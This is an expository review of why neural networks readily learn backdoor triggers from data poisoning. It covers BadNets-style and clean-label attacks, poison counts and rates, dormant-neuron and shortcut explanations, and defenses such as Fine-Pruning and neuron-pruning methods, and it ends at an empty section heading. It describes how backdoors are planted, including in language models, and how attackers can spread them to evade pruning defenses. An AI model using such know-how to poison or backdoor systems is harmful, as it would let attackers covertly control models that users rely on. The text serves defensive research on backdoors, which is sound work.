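# Why neural networks learn backdoor triggers so readily

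## What a backdoor is and what has to be explained

A backdoor, or trojan, in a neural network is a learned rule that produces an attacker-chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and leaves the network's other behavior unchanged. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in the corner of a photograph, a pair of reading glasses or a phrase in a text. Attackers can plant a backdoor just by altering a few training examples, because the network then learns the rule through ordinary training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes this kind of data poisoning from availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, and from targeted poisoning, which changes its answer on a few particular inputs. A backdoor can work on inputs that nobody had in mind during training, provided the attacker adds the trigger to them.

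Researchers described the first backdoors of this kind in 2017. Creating one takes very few altered training examples, in some experiments a few dozen among tens or hundreds of thousands of unaltered ones. Researchers still disagree about why so few are enough.

### How a classifier learns

Most of the early research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In supervised training such a network receives examples, each of them an image $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ that names its class. The network is a function $f_\theta$ whose behavior depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. For any image it computes a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. A loss function $L$ turns each answer into a penalty, small when the network puts a high probability on the label and large when it does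 not. Training searches for the parameters that make the average penalty over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The search uses gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, and shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions. Examples the network does badly on generally produce larger shifts than examples it already gets right. The calculation treats wrong labels the same way as right ones. Over many steps, the network comes to rely on features, which are properties of the input that it can detect and use for its prediction. Both the outline of a wing and a blue background can be features for "airplane".

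These networks usually have far more parameters than they need to fit the data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so the network had about 33 parameters per training image. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones, the network still fitted the training set perfectly, and training took longer by only a small factor. It then classified 9.78% of the test images correctly, which is no better than chance, compared with 85.75% for the same network trained on the true labels.

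### The basic attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks the result on private test images. A dishonest trainer has to deliver a network that passes this check but misbehaves when the trigger is present. In their first experiments, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, they copied randomly chosen training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels, and trained a standard network on the originals and copies together.

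An attacker free to change the architecture could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues ruled that out, because the customer fixes the architecture. Training therefore has to produce the detector within the weights of a network of ordinary design.

It did so easily. Across all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another, its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a normally trained network, and in some cases it was lower. On images with the trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.09% of the time. In a harder variant, the trigger was meant to raise the network's answer by one, so the network had to recognize both the digit and the trigger. It gave the planned answer on more than 99% of triggered images.

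The results were more mixed for a detector of US street signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, and the backdoored detectors misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. But accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell with all three triggers, and with the bomb it fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

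These experiments left open how few altered examples were enough. The attacker ran the training, sometimes adjusting the step size or batch size to make it converge, and Gu and colleagues stressed that the digit attack worked when altered images made up only 10% of the training set. Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues tested a weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data and could only add examples. Adding around 50 to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%.

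### The measures, with a worked example

A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker has altered, and the rest are clean examples. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training set. In the notation of *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), the rate is $\varepsilon = M/N$, where $M$ is the poison count and $N$ is the size of the training set. The target class is the label that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs.

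Two further measures apply to the finished network. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give it a precise form. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, the rate is

$$\Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

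The condition on the right excludes images that belong to the target class, since even a network without a backdoor would assign most of them to that class. The two measures need to be read together, because a network that answered "airplane" to every picture would have an attack success rate of 100% if that were the target class, but a clean accuracy of only 10% on ten equally large classes.

Suppose an attacker poisons 0.5% of CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target class. Of the 50,000 training images, 250 then carry the trigger and the label "airplane". If the attacker picked them at random, about 225 of them show something else, such as a frog or a truck, while the class also contains 5,000 genuine airplanes. Poisoned examples contribute one in 200 terms to the average loss that training minimizes. With batches of 50 images, the network sees a poisoned one about once every four batches.

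At this rate, four of the six attacks compared in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) came close to 100% success. By Turner's measure, a success rate near 100% means that the network classifies almost all of the 9,000 non-airplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set as "airplane" once they carry the trigger, although none of them were in its training data. Lower poisoning rates are also common. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares attacks and defenses under uniform conditions, tests five rates from 10% down to 0.1%, which is 50 CIFAR-10 training images.

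The example is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker can change labels. Its weakness is that a person looking through the data may notice a frog labeled "airplane". In a clean-label attack every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so the attacker can add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The simplest version hardly works. Turner and colleagues put the trigger on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, and the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. They attribute this to the network already being able to classify these images by their content. The loss on them gets small without the trigger, so training does little to tie the trigger to the label. When they first distorted the images slightly to make the content harder to classify, 75 poisoned examples were enough to exceed 50% success on half the classes.

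Figures from Li and colleagues show the same divide at a poisoning rate of 1%. Their four dirty-label attacks all exceeded 97% success, while the two clean-label attacks reached 62% and 54%. NIST also notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the trigger as competing with the real content of the class, but reports that a pattern computed from a simple formula can still be highly effective at low poisoning rates, without the optimization that many earlier clean-label attacks relied on.

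### What an explanation must account for

A few training examples are enough to teach a network a backdoor, the backdoor also works on inputs the network has never seen with the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changes. An explanation of backdoors has to account for all three facts.

Evidence from several kinds of model shows that a few poisoned examples are enough to install a backdoor. Turner and colleagues repeated the dirty-label attack of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set. The 50 examples Chen and colleagues used were less than 0.01% of their training set, and about 250 poisoned documents have been enough to backdoor language models of several sizes. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that even a single poisoned example can install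 a backdoor with high probability, given only general facts about the data, such as how many data points there are and how widely they are spread.

The rule the network learns is fairly specific to the trigger and indifferent to nearly everything else in the picture. It extends easily to new images, and in the Post-it experiment it extended to a physical object under natural light. It is much less tolerant of changes in the trigger. In the face-recognition experiments of Chen and colleagues, different people wearing one particular pair of reading glasses set off the backdoor, but a different pair did not. Wu and colleagues tested a small patch in different positions. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. That pattern disappeared on a related dataset with 100 classes.

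Reports differ on how much backdoor attacks reduce clean accuracy. Turner and colleagues saw no apparent effect in their clean-label attacks, except when every image of the target class carried the trigger. The network then relied entirely on the trigger and failed to recognize the class without it. Li and colleagues report larger losses. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracy was 89.12% without poisoning, 85.43% with the BadNets attack at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 85.56% at a rate of 1%. If the poisoned examples were doing harm by displacing clean ones, a tenfold cut in their number should have recovered more of the loss, so the gap probably has more to do with other details of the set-up. On a set of German traffic signs, they found that the same attack at 10% lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point.

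Backdoors are odd when compared with ordinary labeling errors. Suppose one photograph of a frog in the training set is mislabeled "truck". A large network can learn to classify that photograph as a truck while still classifying other frogs correctly, so it has stored an exception without learning a general rule. Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale, corrupting anywhere from none to all of the labels. Their networks fitted every corrupted CIFAR-10 training set perfectly and still made use of whatever correct labels remained, though test error rose steadily with the share of wrong ones.

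A network could in principle memorize 250 poisoned photographs as separate exceptions. It would fit them all and stay accurate on clean images, but it would still label a new image with the trigger correctly, so there would be no backdoor. The size of networks therefore explains how they can fit poisoned examples, but not why they do so by learning the trigger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about learning in general, that the capacity to fit any labels does not explain why a network generalizes.

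Turner and colleagues found some direct evidence that the network does not store poisoned images as individual exceptions. During training, they measured the loss on these images with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was as low as on clean images, and often lower, but without the trigger it stayed high until the end of training. If the network had memorized the individual photographs, removing a small corner pattern should have changed the loss much less.

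Researchers have proposed a number of explanations since 2017, and they do not all exclude one another:

- Networks contain dormant neurons, which are nearly inactive on clean inputs, and the backdoor takes them over.
- The trigger is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the task is about, and networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on simple predictive features before complex ones.
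- Poisoned examples are easier than clean ones, so the network learns them faster, early in training.
- Backdoors are possible because models have spare memorization capacity, which measures how many irrelevant regions of input space a class of models can label arbitrarily while staying correct on real data.
- A trigger is a feature like any other in the data, and the network learns it in the same way.
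- Success depends on the poison count rather than the poisoning rate, so that adding clean data does little to dilute the attack.
- The strength of a backdoor depends on whether training is lazy, with internal features that stay nearly fixed, or involves feature learning, in which they adapt to the data and can come to represent the trigger.
- In language models, particular internal components recognize the trigger and pass a signal on to the output.

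## Unused neurons as the first explanation, from 2017

The earliest explanation of backdoors is that training on poisoned examples turns dormant neurons, which clean inputs rarely activate, into a trigger detector without changing the neurons the network uses for clean inputs. That would explain why clean accuracy barely changes. The explanation can be tested, because if it is right, removing the dormant neurons should remove the backdoor.

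A neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and then adds a constant called the bias. In most of the networks discussed here, it outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise, so a neuron can be completely inactive. In convolutional networks, the usual type for images in 2017, each layer slides a set of small filters over the picture, and researchers usually count each filter as one neuron.

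### Neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked inside their backdoored networks for the trigger detector. In the digit classifiers, some filters in the first layer seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. The street-sign networks had no such filters, partly, the researchers thought, because the signs and therefore the triggers appeared at many sizes and angles. They suggested that these networks build the detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not change the average activity of the other neurons in that layer.

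Gu and colleagues then tested whether these neurons contributed to the backdoor. They retrained the final layers of the US street-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of images with the trigger, while a network that had never had a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The same neurons still fired on the trigger. When the researchers multiplied the weights feeding into them by 20, accuracy on triggered images fell to 45.1%, so the neurons did contribute to the backdoor. But accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3%, and to 59.4% when the weights were multiplied by 100. Either the neurons were already slightly active on clean images, or the larger weights made them start firing on those images.

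### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned the observation into a defense. They argued that backdoors succeed because networks have spare learning capacity, and that a defender could take it away. They tested this on a face recognizer with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a recognizer of spoken digits with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note. The defense has three steps:

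1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by a set amount (4% in the pruning experiments).
3. Fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further on clean data.

Pruning first removed neurons that were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate fell sharply. This drop came after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network. The neurons necessary for handling clean inputs were pruned last.

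Attack success rates in the three networks were as follows:

| Network | No defense | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The full defense lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack's success rate on traffic signs is harder to reduce because any wrong answer counted as a success.

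Liu and colleagues also used dormant neurons to explain why fine-tuning alone often failed. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of neurons that are active on the training data, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves dormant neurons unchanged. The results for spoken digits and traffic signs fit this explanation. The face recognizer fits it less well, since fine-tuning alone removed its backdoor completely. If the backdoor depended only on neurons that were dormant on clean faces, it should have survived, unless changes elsewhere in the network stopped those neurons from affecting the output.

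### A backdoor that does not need dormant neurons

Pruning by activity can only remove neurons that clean inputs do not use, so it fails if the backdoor is in neurons they do use. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training can put it there. In their modified face recognizer, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant with or without the trigger, and clean and triggered faces activated the same remaining neurons. In the modified networks for traffic signs and spoken digits, all the activity was in about 3% and 15% of the layer's neurons, respectively.

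A defender who prunes such a network first removes neurons that do nothing. The attack on the face recognizer weakened only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. For spoken digits, lowering the attack's success rate to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the same neurons can serve both clean inputs and the backdoor. The trigger can make them fire more strongly than clean inputs do, or it can suppress neurons that clean inputs normally activate. Adding fine-tuning still helped, because clean data now activated the neurons that carried the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell to 0% for faces and digits and to 37% for traffic signs.

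Backdoors therefore do not require dormant neurons. The experiment does not show where in the network a backdoor forms during ordinary training, when nobody is trying to evade pruning. Most of the later research on image networks is relevant to that question.

### Neurons with unusual activity or sensitivity

If a trigger makes some neurons fire very strongly, a defender could look for high activity instead of low. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained to recognize 43 classes of German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger. They compared several measures of activity across the 128 neurons of the last convolutional layer and found that the trigger affected the maximum activation most.

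Pruning the neurons with the highest activations lowered the attack success rate only from 81.6% to 48.4%, and it reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A stricter threshold lowered the success rate to 43.0% but left clean accuracy 5.5 points below its original level. The pruned neurons therefore carried some of the backdoor, but much of it seems to have depended on neurons with lower activations.

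Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for sensitive neurons instead. They scaled the weights $w$ of each neuron by $1+\delta$ and its bias $b$ by $1+\xi$, and searched for the small changes that did the most damage on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L_{\text{clean}}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

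Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the changes, and $\odot$ means that each neuron gets its own scaling. Wu and Wang applied this to 18-layer image networks (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10. Changes of the same size caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one. In the backdoored networks, most of the misclassified images went to the target class, even though none of them contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to dormant neurons, which a small increase in weight or bias can switch on.

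They then searched for a set of neurons whose removal would keep clean accuracy high and make the network stable under such changes. With 500 clean images, this lowered success rates of 93% or more to below 1% for five of six attacks, and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. For an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image, the method removed 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, or just under 5%. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer lowered the success rate to 0.43%, and the network still classified 99% of clean digits correctly.

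This is good evidence that a backdoor often depends on a small set of neurons, but weaker evidence that those neurons are dormant. When Wu and Wang ran Fine-Pruning on the same six attacks, the blended attack still succeeded 65% of the time, and two attacks whose trigger differs from image to image succeeded 21% and 32% of the time. Fine-Pruning prunes only neurons in the last convolutional layer that have low activity on clean images, so the neurons it missed must have been in other layers or active on clean images. Wu and Wang also pruned neurons chosen without the scaling test. The success rate still fell once they had removed more than 5% of the neurons, but so did clean accuracy, because the backdoor neurons were mixed in with useful ones.

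A later defense, *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses the same kind of neuron noise to detect backdoors. It combines the noise with a mask that divides the features in a network's last hidden layer into those needed for correct answers and the rest. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified networks as backdoored or clean in 97% of cases on average across ResNet-18 and two other architectures.

With the original patch attack of Gu and colleagues, the features the mask left over classified clean images almost as well as the ones it selected, with a loss of 0.26 against 0.21, so the mask had not isolated anything harmful. With three newer attacks with subtler triggers, the loss on the leftover features was between 2.25 and 2.80. The researchers conclude that the newer backdoors are easier to separate from normal features. But guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3,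 so most of these figures could also mean that the leftover features contained little information of any kind.

### Links between early and late layers

Another line of research compares whole networks instead of single neurons. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits. They fed each network clean and triggered images and calculated the correlation $\rho$ between the activities of every pair of neurons. They used $1-\rho$ as the distance between two neurons, so that neurons that fire together are close, and then connected pairs of neurons, closest first. As more distant pairs are connected, loops of neurons form and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the difference between the distances at which it forms and fills in.

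The backdoored networks had more strongly correlated neurons on average, and their most persistent loop lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 99% level. In backdoored networks, the most persistent loop often contained a link between a neuron in an early layer and one in a late layer, which was very rare in clean networks. Zheng and colleagues call this link a short cut and compare it to a reflex. A trigger is often a small local pattern that early layers can recognize, and the network's output depends heavily on whether those layers detect it.

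These links are statistical, so the two neurons need not be directly connected. If the trigger activates one neuron near the input and another near the output, the two will be correlated even if the signal passed through every layer in between.

The approach detected backdoored networks well among the researchers' own networks. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one, was between 0.89 and 0.97 for four combinations of dataset and architecture. On networks from a public competition, it was 0.87 for one architecture and 0.69 for another. The competition was part of TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists the link between shallow and deep layers among the program's findings.

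Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, repeated the analysis with 70 ResNet-18 networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The average persistence of the five longest-lasting loops was 0.099 in clean networks and higher for every attack. The average was 0.176 for the patch attack of Gu and colleagues and 0.195 for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, but only 0.108 for an attack that slightly warps the image, well within the spread among clean networks.

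Dolatabadi and colleagues found similar differences in networks without backdoors. For example, persistence was higher in networks that relied on a person's gender to predict hair color, and in ResNet-18 networks trained on "unlearnable" images, which are altered to stop networks from learning anything useful from them. But in a different architecture, four of the six kinds of unlearnable data lowered average persistence. Long loops may therefore be a sign that a network relies on an easy cue, at least in certain architectures, but they are not specific to backdoors.

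### Separate neurons or shared ones

The newest evidence suggests that a backdoor can be easy to separate from the rest of a network without having neurons of its own. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a long list of numbers. Every layer reads these lists and adds something to them. For each layer $l$, the researchers compared the numbers $x^l$ for a clean image with the numbers $x_t^l$ for the same image with the trigger, and averaged the difference over a set of image pairs $P$:

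$$r^l = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)\in P} (x_t^l - x^l)$$

The result is a direction, a combination of all the numbers in the list. When the researchers added it to clean images inside the network, the network assigned 94% of them to the target class. They then changed the weights so that no layer could add anything along one such direction. Across 33 backdoored networks, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy from 82.8% to 82.0%. It failed only for a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Finding the direction requires knowing the trigger, so the method is useful for studying backdoors but is not a practical defense.

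A direction can involve many neurons, each of which also has other functions. This may be why searches for backdoor neurons produce mixed results even when the backdoor is simple.

Karayalçin and colleagues also followed the trigger through the layers. A vision transformer has one extra list of numbers, the class token, which collects information from the patches and determines the answer. In the early layers, information about a fixed trigger stayed in the patches that contained the trigger. It then appeared suddenly in the class token, over two or three layers whose position depended on the attack. The trigger passed through the network in stages, with no sign that it skipped from the first layers to the last.

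*DetectViT* (2026) reports a related difference in the attention heads, which move information between image patches. A conspicuous trigger patch draws the attention of all the heads, whereas a faint trigger spread over the whole image captures some heads fully and others only partly.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that 12 common attacks on convolutional networks all leave prominent backdoor neurons. They also found that an attacker who controls training can spread a backdoor across the whole network. Ordinary training therefore often produces neurons that a defender can identify, although a backdoor can work without them.

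Pruning the least active neurons has given poor results in several other kinds of network:

- *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points left the success rate unchanged in three settings, and the drops in the others were within the variation between runs.
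- In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns models that generate molecules, removing the least active 10%, 20% and 30% of neurons left success rates of 95%, 67% and 54%. At 30%, the share of valid molecules had fallen to 86%.
- In language models, *ToxScreen* (2026) found that pruning weakened one backdoor faster than it weakened general ability, while another persisted and sometimes grew stronger.

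*Temporal Poisoning* explains its result by arguing that a clean-label attacker does not edit the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. This argument is doubtful, because a dirty-label attacker who only supplies data does not edit the weights either. Fine-Pruning also reduced the success rates of the two clean-label attacks that Wu and Wang tested to 3.4% and 0.3%, though fine-tuning without pruning achieved most of that reduction.

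### Small and heavily pruned networks

Small networks showed little resistance to backdoors in experiments, although they should resist them if backdoors depend on a large stock of idle neurons. Gu and colleagues' digit classifier had only 48 filters and about 280,000 parameters, yet it learned all 90 backdoors they tried. Wu and Wang backdoored MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones. Removing more than 5% of its neurons caused a large drop in clean accuracy, so it had fewer to spare than the other networks they tested.

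Heavy pruning does not reliably prevent backdoors either. The pruning-aware networks of Liu and colleagues kept both the normal task and the backdoor in a small fraction of one layer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports backdoor behavior in a MobileNetV2 with half its weights removed. *CatBack* (2025) tested transformers on tabular data, and most backdoors survived pruning of up to 90% of the feed-forward neurons followed by fine-tuning. The exceptions occurred in one of the two architectures, on two-class tasks with relatively few examples.

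All these networks still did their ordinary task well, or recovered after fine-tuning, so none of them was short of capacity. Even the digit classifier had more than four parameters for each of its 60,000 training images. The results show that a backdoor needs very little capacity beyond what the normal task uses, but not that it needs none. Spare capacity also doesn't have to take the form of idle neurons, because memorization capacity, as Manoj and Blum defined it in 2021, is a property of a whole class of models and not of individual neurons.

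## Triggers as shortcuts, from 2020

Spare capacity does not explain why training settles on the trigger instead of memorizing the poisoned examples. Research in 2020 on a more ordinary failure suggested that this happens because neural networks often rely on an easy cue that happens to match the labels in their training data, and a trigger is a very easy cue.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test data that resemble the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, a classifier may recognize cows on grass but not on a beach, because it relies on the grass. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan,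 and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The researchers reproduced the effect with a small network and drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once position no longer matched shape. Classifying by shape and classifying by position both fit every training example, so nothing in the training data favored shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this particular shortcut.

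Backdoored networks similarly do well on ordinary test images but fail on images with the trigger. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists data poisoning as a deliberate source of spurious correlations, which link a label to a feature irrelevant to the task. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) argues that in models that process program code, some shortcuts work as triggers even when no attacker planted them.

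### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone.

The paper's smallest dataset has two classes. The first number in each example, $x_1$, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates them. The second number, $x_2$, is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so separating them takes two cuts, for instance at −0.5 and 0.5. Both numbers predict the label perfectly, and the rest are random noise. A network that used both would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to change both.

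Shah and colleagues proved that ordinary training does not produce such a network. For a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $k$ neurons, they showed that after a few steps of gradient descent the weights from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to each hidden neuron $j$ satisfy, with high probability,

$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

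The first weight is larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$. The weight on $x_2$ hardly moves from its random starting value.

Experiments on larger datasets gave the same result. In one, all 50 features predicted the label perfectly, but one feature needed a single cut and the other 49 needed four each. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the others at once. The same happened with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

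Networks used the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy while each complex feature allowed 100%, but the networks still used only the simple one and scored about 95%. Shah and colleagues also joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, always pairing a zero with an automobile and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify 95.4% of the photographs correctly without it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) found a related pattern, in which models trained on real photographs depended on only a few combinations of the input numbers.

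### Which cues networks choose

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave networks several equally good cues and observed which ones the networks used. The images were drawings that varied in color, size, shape and orientation. In the training set, all four properties changed together, so one class might contain only small red squares at a certain angle. The researchers then tested the networks on mixed combinations, where different cues led to different answers.

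A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied on color. The fully connected network and the vision transformer used only color, while the convolutional network also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. These results were similar across ten runs with different random starting parameters. When the researchers removed color from the cues, the networks relied most on size. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

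Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how much of the space of possible parameter settings each kind of solution fills. Many settings fit the training set perfectly, some by using color and others by using shape. If color solutions fill more of the space, training is more likely to end in one of them. To test this, they trained a convolutional network to use one particular cue, shifted its parameters by a random amount, and retrained it on the data where all the cues agreed. Networks that started near a color solution returned to color even after large shifts. Those that started near solutions for other cues increasingly switched to color as the shifts grew, and orientation was abandoned after the smallest shifts. These results largely matched the order in the first experiment, except that shape withstood larger shifts than size, the reverse of their earlier order.

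They then asked why color solutions are so common, and estimated how complex each cue is. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It is impossible to compute in general, so they used the number of parameters in the smallest network that could fit the labels with less than 1% error. Color needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. A result from earlier research connects complexity to how common a function is:

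$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $p(f)$ is the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce the function $f$, $\tilde{K}(f)$ is its approximate complexity, and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants. Each additional unit of complexity lowers the upper limit on $p(f)$ by the same factor. Gradient descent does not choose parameters at random, so the result explains what trained networks do only if training tends to find the most common kinds of solution. The retraining experiment supports this assumption for one architecture.

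A cue can also be easy to use for reasons other than a simple decision boundary. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They built inputs from a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

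The vectors $w$ spread each feature over the input, and the factors $\alpha$ set its strength. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was strong enough, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even if it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias was small in purely linear networks. It appeared with just one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output), and it grew with the number of layers.

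In image experiments by Hermann and colleagues, a standard network relied on the larger of two objects even when the smaller one's color predicted the label better. This is hard to reconcile with backdoors, since a patch of a few pixels makes an excellent trigger. But in their model, a feature's strength depends on both how much of the picture it fills and how much its values vary. A small, high-contrast patch in a fixed position could therefore be highly available. Availability may also depend on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which analyzes networks through an approximation called the neural tangent kernel, found that shortcuts became more available as their correlation with the true label rose.

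### From shortcuts to triggers

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, all 250 poisoned images have the trigger and the label "airplane", but about 225 of them show another class. One rule based on the trigger is far simpler than 225 or so separate exceptions, since detecting a fixed patch takes little more than a weighted sum of a few pixels. Simplicity bias would explain why the network learns the trigger instead of memorizing the photographs.

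The comparison with Shah's data is inexact, because the simple feature there was informative in every example, while the trigger here appears in only 0.5% of the training images and in fewer than 5% of those labeled "airplane". The network still has to learn ordinary features to classify the other 49,750 images, which helps explain why clean accuracy barely changes. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every image of the target class, the network relied on it entirely, as in Shah's experiments.

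With ordinary shortcuts, most examples contain the cue, and a large network may memorize the few that do not, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out. In a poisoned dataset, only a few examples contain the cue, so those are the ones a network might memorize. Simplicity bias explains why a network would learn one rule rather than memorize many exceptions, but not how it can learn the rule from so few examples. In the mathematical model of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), rarer triggers have to be stronger to succeed.

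Clean-label attacks are also hard to explain by the simplicity of the trigger alone. In these attacks, the trigger and the content predict the same label on every poisoned image, just as the simple and complex features do in Shah's data. The simplest clean-label attack hardly works, although the network should easily learn the trigger if only simplicity mattered. A conflict between the content and the label therefore seems to matter too.

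### A shallow branch that learns the backdoor first

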